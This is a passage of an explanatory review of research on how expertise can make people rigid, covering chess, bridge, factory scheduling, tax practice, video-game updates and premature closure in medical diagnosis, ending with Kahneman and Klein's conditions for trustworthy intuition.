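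Differences between occupations can also reflect who chooses a job and who stays in it. Hecht and Proffitt found that waitresses with more years of experience made larger errors (r = 0.41), and argued that the job was therefore unlikely to simply attract people who are bad at the task. But the same correlation could arise if waitresses who make larger errors are more likely to stay. Suppose that half of all new waitresses watch the rim of the glass, and that only 10% of them leave each year, because they rarely spill anything, compared with 20% of the others. After ten years, rim-watchers would make up 76% of those who remain, even though no individual had changed how she saw a glass.

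Grandmasters may resist the Einstellung effect because of what they learned on the way to the title, or because inflexible players rarely earn it. None of the studies described here followed the same people as they gained skill, so they cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is right, more practice would not make a weaker player more flexible.

### When knowledge helps and when it hurts

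In most of the results, the relation between expertise and the Einstellung effect depends on the task. More skilled people tend to be less susceptible when they work on the task they are skilled at and are able to find the better solution. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from chess. Knowledge is more likely to do harm when a task uses material from a field but the knowledge doesn't help solve it, as in Wiley's puzzles. Years in a job, without any measure of skill, predict little about susceptibility, at least among people who serve drinks.

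Some results do not fit the other findings. In Sheridan and Reingold's chess experiment, experts chose the familiar move as often as novices did when it was a good one, although this occurred in a single position. Ricks and colleagues did not clearly reproduce the finding that baseball knowledge hurts performance, even with puzzles designed to make it do so.

A more serious exception comes from accounting. Wiley describes a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The accountants were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly. Applying tax law is part of an accountant's job, so this result is hard to dismiss as a test outside their field. Bilalić and colleagues argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which bridge players are no longer experts,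 but this argument is less convincing for accountants, who deal with new tax rules throughout their careers.

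## Experts after a change of rules

The basic rules of bridge rarely change, while accountants regularly have to learn new tax rules. According to a theory by the management researcher Erik Dane, this difference should affect how rigid experts in the two fields become. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), he argues that experts can avoid cognitive entrenchment, because it depends on how varied their work is and whether they pay attention to things outside their field, as well as on their expertise.

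In this theory, experts have larger schemas than novices, with more connections between the parts (summarized in Law Department Management Blog's *Cognitive entrenchment, a term that describes the rigidity that may encrust expertise*). These connections help experts decide quickly, but they may also make it harder to revise any one part. In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2021) compares expertise to software. Programmers sometimes cannot update a component because too much of the program depends on it, and Kilov speculates that skills built on other skills may become brittle for the same reason.

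Dane argues that varied work should help because it keeps forcing experts to revise their schemas before these become fixed. Variety may also make good intuitions harder to develop, since they require a fairly stable environment. Dane's argument is theoretical, so evidence of what happens to experts when rules change has to come from other work.

### Bridge against a computer

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg published the best-known experiment on how experts respond to a change of rules. They had expert and novice bridge players play modified versions of the game against a computer. In bridge, two pairs of players bid for the number of rounds, or tricks, they expect to win, then play their cards to try to win that many.

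Some of the changes were perceptual, and others affected the deep structure of the game. Renaming the suits, for example, would change how bridge looks but not which card a player should choose. Letting the lowest card decide who starts the next trick would change the strategy. As Bilalić and colleagues describe the results, experts had more trouble than novices with the deep changes, while novices had more trouble with the perceptual ones. The experts still outscored the novices in the modified game. Bilalić and colleagues do not give the size of the losses, so it is unclear how much of the experts' lead survived.

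Other descriptions of the experiment differ. Kilov, citing a 1992 publication by the same researchers, writes that any rule change generally hurt experts more than novices. This agrees with the first description only if perceptual changes do not count as rule changes. Wiley describes the modification as a new bidding procedure.

The disagreement matters because it concerns the most informative part of the result, which is that experts lost more from the rule changes while novices lost more from the perceptual ones. If experts lost more simply because they had more to lose, they should have lost more from both kinds of change. The reversal suggests that novices depend on how the game looks and experts on how it works.

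### A larger drop and a lower level

Experts can lose more than novices from a change without being rigid. Suppose that a player's score has several parts. B is what any newcomer can manage. G comes from knowledge that is useful under both sets of rules, such as keeping track of which cards have been played. S comes from knowledge that is useful only under the old rules. Finally, I is the cost of mistakes that old habits cause under the new rules. Then

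score before the change = B + G + S

score after the change = B + G − I

loss = S + I

Suppose an expert has B = 20, G = 30 and S = 30, for a starting score of 80. If I = 10, the score falls to 40. A novice with B = 20, G = 0 and S = 5 falls from 25 to 20. The expert loses eight times as many points as the novice but still scores twice as high.

Of the expert's 40 lost points, 30 come from knowledge that no longer applies. Even a perfectly flexible expert would lose those at first. The other ten are due to rigidity. Experts would fall below complete newcomers only if the harm from their old habits (I) were greater than the benefit of their general skill (G). The bridge experts' continued lead therefore doesn't show that their old habits did no harm, because their general card sense may have more than made up for it.

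Bilalić and colleagues use the same reasoning when they object that altered bridge is a new game. Kilov illustrates their point with an example from sport. Major League Baseball players routinely hit balls travelling at over 153 kilometres an hour, but professional hitters failed against the softball champion Jenny Finch, who pitched a larger ball at about 110. Finch's pitching style and the different field made much of their skill useless. Their failure is not evidence of rigidity, because nobody would expect people with no batting experience to do better.

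It is hard to say how much a game has to change before it becomes a new one. Kilov defines a field by the situations people can reach by following its rules, so if the rules change enough, people can stop being experts even though their abilities stay the same. But the rules of chess have changed over the centuries, and it is still the same game. Kilov accepts that the changes to bridge were arbitrary, yet counts the result as evidence that expertise is brittle.

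Whether altered bridge counts as bridge is partly a matter of definition. To find out whether experts are rigid, researchers need to estimate I, which they can do by looking for mistakes that would have been correct under the old rules.

### Factory schedulers who tried forbidden moves

A small study of factory scheduling found such mistakes. Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989), in *PERFORMANCE =/= BEHAVIOR*, compared three professional schedulers, with six to 20 years of experience, with six undergraduates who had just learned the task. Participants moved magnetic cards around a board to rearrange jobs on three machines, for instance after a machine shut down. The problems came from the professionals' own factory, but the researchers ruled out some moves that were allowed there.

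On an easy problem, the professionals took 1.0 minutes on average and the students 3.6. All three professionals made exactly the same moves and said they already knew the solution. On a harder problem, in which raw materials would arrive late, their advantage nearly disappeared. They took 15.5 minutes and the students 17.2. The professionals began with identical moves, then repeatedly proposed moves the experiment did not allow.

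Three experts are too few to compare times reliably. The recordings of what they said and did are more useful because they show the experts trying to apply the old rules after learning the new ones. Huguenard and colleagues conclude that the experts had not lost their knowledge but were searching for a solution to a version of the problem that matched their job instead of the one they had been given.

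The professionals did at least find out that these moves were forbidden. An accountant who applies an outdated rule may get no such warning.

### Tax practitioners and a decided case

Wiley and Kilov both cite *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) as an example of experts doing worse than novices, but its results were more mixed. The study compared experienced tax practitioners from multinational accounting firms with students taking an introductory tax course. Participants read about a case that had already been decided, then worked on a new problem so the researchers could see whether they applied what they had read.

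In the first of three experiments, participants applied an earlier case to a later problem only to a limited extent, and practitioners and students did not differ. In the other two, the researchers tried to help by having participants think about the earlier case in a way that suited the later problem, or by giving them several relevant cases. This help made students more likely to apply the cases but practitioners less likely to.

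Marchant and colleagues had expected the help to benefit the practitioners. When they looked more closely at the answers, they found that it had benefited only the less experienced ones. The more experienced practitioners had a well-practised rule for such cases, and the help seems to have brought it to mind, where it competed with the new information.

This is better evidence of rigidity than the bridge experiment, partly because the practitioners were working in their own field. The result is also hard to attribute to a general difference between accountants and students, because more experienced practitioners differed from less experienced ones. However, the researchers arrived at their explanation only after seeing the results, so it needed a new test.

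Their next study, *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1993), found no such disadvantage. Participants were 38 professionals and 63 graduate students, who received three earlier cases and a tax problem. For some participants, one case resembled the problem only superficially and another shared its underlying structure. Both professionals and students usually applied the structurally similar case and ignored the superficially similar one. This shows that tax experts are not generally bad at using new cases. It does not refute the 1991 result, because we would expect rigidity only if the problem also called up a practised rule that gave the wrong answer.

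A second experiment, with 128 professionals and 146 students, varied the outcomes of the earlier cases, and this changed which cases people used. The researchers conclude that practical considerations can outweigh similarity in a field where people argue for one side. An expert who does not use a relevant case may therefore have seen it and decided that it would not help.

The 1991 result fits poorly with Dane's theory, under which practitioners who work with changing tax law should be less prone to entrenchment. But a field can change often while one of its rules stays the same for decades, and people may become entrenched in that rule. Neither study compared practitioners whose rules had changed often with others whose rules had not.

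### Professional teams after a game update

Makers of online video games change the rules several times a year, which lets researchers study how thousands of people adapt outside the laboratory. Simmons (2019) describes a study of professional Defense of the Ancients 2 (Dota 2) players by Julien Clement, an organizations researcher at Stanford. In the game, two teams of five players each try to destroy a structure in the other team's fortress. Each player controls a hero with particular powers, and the best teams can earn millions of dollars from a single tournament.

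Clement obtained a record of every mouse click by 275 teams in more than 14,000 matches between 2014 and 2017. To measure how much a team's strategy had changed, he compared its sequences of actions with an algorithm biologists developed to compare DNA.

Some updates changed the general rules, while others changed only the powers of certain heroes. Even a small change to one hero can affect a whole team's best strategy. If a hero can slow an opponent for five seconds instead of three, both that hero and any strategy based on restricting opponents' movement become more attractive. After updates to heroes, most teams switched heroes but kept their usual strategy. Some began to revise it only several weeks later. Immediately after an update, teams tried fewer new ideas than in stable periods.

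Updates to heroes resemble the optional switches that Pope-Caldwell and Washburn studied, because the old strategy still works. Waiting could also be sensible, since teams that tried a new strategy after an update were more likely to lose that match. They did better than other teams in the long run, but part of this advantage may have come from good teams being more willing to experiment. After changes to the general rules, adapting brought no clear benefit. Clement argues that everyone could see the need to adapt, so no team gained an edge.

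Clement did not compare professionals with amateurs, so the study cannot show that expertise caused the delay. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Tran and colleagues, 2021) compared players of different skill in League of Legends, a similar game. The gap between good and bad players widened after an update, even though the game's makers were trying to make play more equal.

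Updates to League of Legends seem to disrupt better players less. An update leaves most of the game unchanged, so good players keep nearly all their useful knowledge, and they may also learn about the changes faster. The deep changes to bridge probably made much more of the experts' knowledge useless, so the two results are compatible. The League of Legends result is the better guide to the modest changes that most professionals face.

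He and colleagues also found that players tended to do better after an update if they took longer breaks between games. Old habits may have weakened during the breaks, but players could also have used the time to rest or to read about the update.

### Cardiologists and the stent warning

Doctors may have to give up a familiar treatment because of new evidence. Drug-eluting stents are small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine to stop it from narrowing again. In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of serious complications, including deaths, when doctors used these stents "off-label", for purposes it had not approved.

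Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire*, by one of the researchers who studied the response, reports that more experienced cardiologists were more likely to keep using the stents. Their colleagues tended to follow them, regardless of their own years in practice. The article argues that experience leads people to rationalize their past choices.

The finding doesn't fully support this explanation. The FDA had issued a warning, not a ban, and a cardiologist could reasonably decide that a stent was still the best option for a particular patient. More experienced doctors may also have treated different kinds of patients. To show that these doctors were wrong to keep using the stents, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without them. The article doesn't include this comparison, and it measures years of experience rather than skill.

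The finding still differs from the chess results. The cardiologists did not have to discover the alternative themselves, because the warning told them there was a problem with what they were doing. If rigidity kept them from changing, it affected how they judged new evidence rather than whether an idea came to mind.

### How long it lasts, and who is being rigid

When rules change, experts seem to keep much of their general understanding and have the most trouble with practised procedures. The bridge experts stayed ahead of the novices, and the schedulers worked through problems methodically but proposed moves they could no longer make. The Dota 2 teams understood which heroes had become stronger but were slower to reconsider how to combine them.

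We know less about how long the difficulty lasts. The scheduling sessions took about two hours each, so they captured only the beginning of any adjustment. The professional gamers' delay of several weeks is a better guide for people who practise full-time and soon see the results of their choices. Cardiologists get slower and less certain feedback, because a complication may appear long after the operation and may have another cause. They probably take longer to correct a mistaken habit, but the stent finding does not include a recovery time.

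Individuals can be rigid without group influence, since the schedulers and tax practitioners did not depend on teammates. Clement, however, attributes the delay in Dota 2 mainly to the division of labour. Each player concentrates on one role, so a change to one hero looks like a problem for one player, and nobody considers what it means for the team. A team could therefore be slow to adapt even if all five members were flexible.

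Communication within the teams gives this explanation some support. Clement estimated how much each team relied on its captain from the signals players sent one another during matches. After updates to heroes, teams in which everyone contributed were more likely to look for a new strategy. Teams with dominant captains adapted faster only when an update obviously affected the whole game. But players were not assigned to teams at random, and flexible people may prefer teams in which everyone has a say.

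If less experienced cardiologists copy a senior colleague, a whole department can keep using a treatment because one person has not changed their mind. A researcher who counted each doctor's decision separately would then overestimate how many of them were individually rigid.

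## Studies of doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) describes studies by Arthur Elstein and colleagues in which doctors thought of one or a few possible diseases within seconds of meeting a patient, while they still knew very little. The doctors then asked questions and ordered tests to check these hypotheses. Doctors need a method like this because they cannot investigate every possible disease and can keep only a few in mind at once. However, their first ideas then influence what they look for and how they interpret what they find.

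Suppose a 68-year-old man has a sudden pain in his side and back because the main artery in his abdomen is leaking. A kidney stone can cause the same pain, and when he phones his family doctor, the doctor suspects one and writes "kidney stone?" in the referral letter. A hospital nurse copies this as "kidney stone". The emergency doctor finds a trace of blood in the man's urine, which fits that diagnosis, and sends him to a ward with a painkiller. When his blood pressure falls that evening, the ward doctor blames the painkiller.

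The family doctor's guess was reasonable. The emergency doctor's mistake was premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately against alternatives. The loss of the question mark is an example of diagnostic momentum, in which a tentative diagnosis is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next.

Like the smothered mate in the chess experiments, a kidney stone is a familiar answer that seems to work. The chess players knew they had to look for a better solution, but doctors must decide for themselves when to stop looking. A doctor who misses the leaking artery may have stopped too soon, or may have kept looking but been unable to think of anything other than a stone.

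Confidence seems to affect whether doctors reconsider. Kourtidis and colleagues gave 194 family doctors two written cases and asked them for a diagnosis and how certain they were, from 0 to 10. The doctors then received further findings that fitted the likely first diagnosis but also suggested others. They changed their diagnosis 48% of the time. Each extra point of initial certainty lowered the odds of a change by about 20%, so a doctor who started at 8 had about half the odds of one who started at 5. In the researchers' later experiments, high confidence was also followed by less searching and more biased evaluation of new information, although doctors who feel sure may have good reason to.

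### Reviews of past errors

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, analysed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers identified 548 contributing factors, nearly six for each case in which they found any. Organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and problems in the doctors' thinking to 74%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

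This is the best-known evidence that premature closure is a major cause of error, but a review of errors alone cannot establish how much harm it does, because doctors also stop considering alternatives when they are right. If they stopped early in 80% of all cases, reviewers would find early stopping in about 80% of the errors even if it did no harm. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier research in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*.

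Hindsight is another problem. Laura Zwaan and colleagues found that reviewers who know the outcome of a case see more bias in the doctor's reasoning. Reviewers who know that the man's artery was leaking will probably think the emergency doctor was careless, but the same notes would look like efficient work if the man really had a kidney stone.

Reviews also differ on how often doctors lack the knowledge they need. In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of malpractice claims, reviewers found failures of judgement in 79% of 181 errors and failures of knowledge in 48%. The reviewers knew how the lawsuits had ended, and they agreed only moderately on what counted as an error.

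The categories of diagnostic error may overlap. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023) lists premature closure among the most common errors, but mentions that a lack of diagnostic skill, such as in interpreting scans, may underlie it. A doctor who cannot interpret a scan may stop looking at it because there seems to be nothing more to learn from it. A reviewer could classify this as either premature closure or missing knowledge.

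### Misleading details in written cases

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers can decide in advance which cases will contain something misleading. They can also include comparison cases without it, as the chess researchers did with matched positions.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) studied whether having recently seen a disease misleads doctors. They had 36 residents (doctors training in a specialty) evaluate the diagnoses of six cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes.

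The 18 second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the cases that resembled earlier ones and 2.19 on the others. They also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. But the 18 first-year residents scored higher on the similar cases, at 2.03, than on the others, at 1.42. Across the two groups, having seen a similar case had no overall effect. Both groups did better on the similar cases when they went back over them more carefully.

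The groups were small and the effect has been hard to repeat, so this is weak evidence that the second-year residents had learned enough to recognise patterns and so to be misled by them. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) used the same method with 117 residents and found no significant bias. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose Similar-Looking Clinical Cases* used a different experiment and found evidence that recent exposure can mislead doctors. In it, 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about one of two diseases. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like the disease they had read about, compared with 0.70 on cases that looked like the other one.

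A misleading detail in the case itself has a clearer effect. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), Mamede and colleagues added a detail to case descriptions that doctors strongly associate with a particular disease but that had nothing to do with the patient's problem. Seventy-two residents diagnosed 12 cases, some with the detail at the beginning, some with it at the end and some without it. On complex cases, they were right 43% of the time without the detail, 36% with it at the end and 18% with it at the beginning. The difference between 43% and 36% was not statistically significant.

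The residents had the same information in both versions by the time they gave a diagnosis, so if the detail were simply misleading evidence, it should have done about the same harm in either place. But an early detail can also suggest a disease before the doctor has read anything else, which affects how the doctor reads the rest.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used these cases to look for premature closure itself. They reasoned that students who accepted an early diagnosis would read the rest of the case faster, while students undecided between two diagnoses would read it more slowly. The 58 medical students worked on four cases of each kind. In one case, a man with liver cirrhosis had once had surgery for prostate cancer, so a student might wrongly conclude that the cancer had returned.

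| Misleading detail | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors that matched the detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 seconds |

Students read significantly faster only when the detail came first, which would save about eight seconds on a 150-word case. This supports the idea of premature closure, although Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students could also have read quickly because they were only looking to confirm their first idea.

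Faster reading does not easily explain the errors, because a misleading detail at the end led to nearly as many matching errors as one at the beginning, without significantly reducing reading time. Premature closure therefore cannot be the only way such a detail causes mistakes. The researchers had also told the students to work as quickly as possible and said that the first impression is often correct, which may have encouraged them to stop early.

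Speed alone is a poor sign of premature closure, because doctors who recognise a disease are often both quick and right. In the 2021 experiment, the 117 residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach correct diagnoses and 129 seconds to reach wrong ones.

### When a colleague has already named a disease

Researchers test diagnostic momentum by varying the diagnosis that comes with the patient. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) did this in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* with a mannequin that had a pulse and answered questions through a loudspeaker. The "patient" was having a heart attack. He said his family doctor had told him by phone to go to hospital. Some participants heard only that the doctor considered it an emergency. Others heard that the doctor suspected a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Participants had four minutes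 to assess him, or five if they had heard the wrong diagnosis.

Justine Staal and others ran two experiments using written cases. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave medical interns referral letters with a correct diagnosis, an incorrect one or none. In the 2024 study, residents saw a colleague's provisional diagnosis, which was correct in half the cases, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

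| Participants | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 students (Meyer and colleagues) | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| 44 physicians (Meyer and colleagues) | 95% | not tested | 65% |
| 39 interns (Staal and colleagues, 2022) | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| 19 residents (Staal and colleagues, 2024) | not tested | 57% | 20% |

(The interns' figures are average scores, with half a point for a partly correct diagnosis.)

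The students' result is the closest in medicine to the chess experiments. Nearly all of those who heard no diagnosis recognised the heart attack, so most of the misled students could presumably have done so too, but 60% of them diagnosed an embolism. The misled students asked as many questions as the others, a median of seven, so they had not simply stopped early. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the diagnosis right, so the problem for most of the misled students may have been which questions they asked.

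The physicians resisted the wrong diagnosis better than the students, but six of 23 still gave it as their own. Meyer and colleagues stopped this trial about halfway because the difference had already passed a limit set in advance, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overestimate effects. The danger to a real patient would also have been lower than the error rate, because 21 of the 23 physicians either recognised the heart attack or ordered an electrocardiogram, which would probably have revealed it. Only 54% of the misled students did either.

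The interns' accuracy did not suffer, although they listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one (about 1.5 on average, compared with 1.85). Staal and colleagues propose that inexperienced doctors reason more analytically and so are harder to mislead. This doesn't fit the simulator experiment, in which students were easily misled. A better explanation may be that the interns had all the information in front of them and no time limit, while the students learned only what they thought to ask about. Each intern diagnosed just two cases of each kind, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

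The gaze recordings complicate the comparison with chess. Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion looked at the evidence for the right diagnosis for 3.9 seconds, about as long as when the suggestion was right, so they had not ignored it. Residents who overcame a wrong suggestion looked at that evidence for 6.3 seconds. They may have understood it because they looked longer, or looked longer because they had noticed something wrong. The residents who were misled seem to have had more trouble interpreting the evidence than finding it.

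Accepting a colleague's diagnosis is often sensible. Suppose a doctor's own examination makes a heart attack twice as likely as an embolism, but the family doctor has diagnosed an embolism. Suppose the family doctor is five times as likely to name an embolism when the patient has one as when the patient is having a heart attack. If the two opinions are independent, an embolism is 2.5 times as likely as a heart attack (5 ÷ 2), and the doctor should change their mind. This argument defends the misled students less well, because their classmates' success suggests that the symptoms clearly indicated a heart attack.

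Doctors do not seem to adjust much to how reliable earlier diagnostic suggestions have been. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 38 residents judged four right and four wrong suggested diagnoses. Half saw all the right ones first. The order made no significant difference, though four cases may be too few to build up trust or suspicion. The residents accepted about 80% of the right diagnoses. Their scores imply that they also accepted about 41% of the wrong ones, although the article's discussion gives 52%. In a pilot test, 15 similar participants who were given no suggestions had correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that were later paired with a wrong diagnosis.

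An earlier, correct diagnosis of one illness can also mislead clinicians about another. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* (2025) describes an experiment in which nurses read about a patient with a possible heart attack. On average, they put the chance of a heart attack at 51% if the patient had no psychiatric diagnosis, 49.5% if the patient had anxiety and 35% if the patient had psychosis. In another experiment, physicians recognised a form of anaemia 59% of the time in a patient without depression and 41% of the time in a patient with depression, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

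### Heart failure in the triage note

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) used hospital records to examine whether such labels matter in ordinary work. They studied 108,019 emergency visits to American veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. Before a doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of cases, the nurse mentioned heart failure, either alongside the symptom or instead of it.

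After adjusting for differences between patients, Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not. When doctors did test, they started about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure. They diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.08% of visits with the mention and 0.23% without it. Within 30 days, however, nearly the same proportion of patients in each group had a diagnosed embolism, 1.2% with the mention and 1.1% without it. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure were apparently just as likely to have an embolism, but doctors took longer to find it.

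The finding about testing is much firmer than the one about delayed diagnosis. The label appeared in about 4,400 visits, and doctors found an embolism in the emergency department in only about two of them, based on the unadjusted rate of 0.05%. They would have found about eleven at the rate for the other visits. Some of the embolisms diagnosed later may also have developed after the visit.

The patients nurses labelled had more severe heart failure and fewer recorded risk factors for an embolism than those they did not, and adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. Patients who told the nurse about their heart failure probably told the doctor too, so that conversation with the doctor, rather than the nurse's note, may have influenced the diagnosis. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song agree that controlled experiments would be useful.

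The critics also questioned the term "anchoring", since earlier studies of it mostly used numbers. As *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) explains, even a random number can influence a person's estimate. A triage label, by contrast, usually carries relevant information. Doctors who give it some weight are not making a mistake, so researchers have to show that they give it too much.

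*Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (2026) found no clear sign that patients do worse when one emergency doctor hands them over to another. We might expect them to do worse if momentum were a major danger. The study covered 21,136 emergency visits to hospitals in Québec that led to admission, about half of which involved a handoff. The adjusted risk of death in hospital was 11% higher after a handoff, with an uncertainty range from 6% lower to 30% higher. The study did not measure whether diagnoses were right, and a new doctor may correct as many errors as they inherit.

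Ward doctors do revise some diagnoses. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (2026), a Swiss study of 515 patients, found that the emergency diagnosis differed from the discharge diagnosis in 10.1% of cases. This figure does not measure how common momentum is. If everyone had still believed in the kidney stone when the patient went home, the two diagnoses would have matched and the case would have counted as a success.

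### Does experience make doctors close earlier?

The 2010 experiment with residents is the main result here that suggests doctors become easier to mislead as they learn, but the larger 2021 experiment did not find the bias on which that result depended. The simulator trials suggest the opposite. A wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points among students and by 30 among physicians, who had typically graduated eight to ten years earlier. This comparison is tentative because the two groups were tested in separate trials. Among the physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who overcame it did not differ significantly in years of practice from those who did not.

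A small simulation study of interns, *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, also found no significant change in premature closure over the internship year. The estimated odds of premature closure fell over the year, but a small increase was possible. One year is too short to show what happens over a career.

These studies measure experience by years or stage of training, so they cannot test whether the most accurate diagnosticians are best at resisting a misleading idea, as the strongest chess players seemed to be.

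### Missed tumours and a missed gorilla

Radiologists are prone to a similar error. After finding one abnormality in an image, they are more likely to miss a second. In the 1960s, researchers called this "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that radiologists were satisfied with the first finding and stopped looking. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021), nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. When researchers did, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, which suggests that they had kept searching.

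*Satisfaction of search* (2026) has reopened the question. In its experiment, which used a task designed to resemble reading medical images, people who missed a second target tended to have ended their search early. Both explanations may be partly right, since a person can stop early on some images and search others without finding the second target.

In a more famous experiment on a different kind of miss, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer (*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 2013). The five scans contained an average of ten nodules each, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the researchers worked. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight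 at it.

This is inattentional blindness, which *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines as failing to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while concentrating on something else. It differs from the Einstellung effect because the radiologists were not looking for a gorilla and did not need to find one to complete their task, and no familiar answer was blocking a better one. The chess players were looking for a shorter checkmate and could not find it. Satisfaction of search is closer to mental set, because a radiologist is supposed to find a second tumour. Even so, the second tumour is an additional answer and does not replace the first.

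The gorilla experiment is also poor evidence that expertise blinds people. In *When Experts Go Blind*, Virginia Hughes (2013) reports that people without medical training who searched the same kind of scans never noticed the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better. Experts in other fields have done both better and worse than novices. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Experts may be better at ignoring what their task does not require, since a gun matters to a police officer but a gorilla is irrelevant to matching fingerprints.

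### Bias or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what causes most diagnostic errors. Geoff Norman and colleagues blame missing knowledge more than biased thinking. Al Essa and colleagues take a similar view, although their experiment shows the effect of a misleading detail. They regard premature closure as a result of bias rather than a bias itself, and argue that doctors are open to bias because they lack knowledge. They say that in some of their earlier experiments, a misleading idea did not harm the diagnoses of doctors who knew which findings distinguish diseases that look alike.

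The simulator experiment is hard to reconcile with this view. Among the misled students, those who recognised the heart attack had scored no better on a test of relevant knowledge than those who did not. Students who had listed spreading pain as a typical symptom of a heart attack were no more likely to ask the patient about it than students who had not. However, the test asked about typical symptoms of a heart attack, not how to tell one from an embolism. The students may not have known how to distinguish the two, which is the kind of knowledge Al Essa and colleagues consider important.

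The balance between the two causes also depends on how difficult the case is. In Mamede and colleagues' complex cases, residents failed 57% of the time without a misleading detail and 82% of the time when one appeared at the beginning. About 57 of every 82 failures with the detail would therefore probably have happened without it, many presumably because the residents did not know enough. In the simulator, 73% of the misled students failed, compared with 8% of those who heard no diagnosis. A wrong idea accounted for most of the failures in the easy simulator case but a minority in the complex ones, so a review of real errors could support either side, depending on which cases it includes.

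Knowledge can also protect a doctor from a wrong idea. A doctor who knows that a leaking artery can cause symptoms like those of a kidney stone has a reason to examine the patient's abdomen. If most misled doctors lack this kind of knowledge, telling them to keep an open mind will do little good, because they will not know what else to look for.

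## Expert judgement scored against outcomes

An emergency doctor who mistakes a leaking artery for a kidney stone may finish the shift without hearing what happened to the patient. Unless somebody reports back, the doctor will remember the case as a routine success and trust the same first impression next time. Researchers have compared experts' judgements with later events to find out when their impressions deserve trust.

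### Cues and feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agree on two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback.

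Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can meet both conditions. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, these nurses detected life-threatening infections before blood tests did. At first they could not explain how, but careful interviews identified the signs they used, including some not yet in the medical literature. People who pick stocks fail the first condition. If public information could reliably predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so a trader can learn little from decades of practice.

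Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe an early 20th-century physician in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid fever before it developed. He felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands before making his prediction, and he was always right because he was infecting them.

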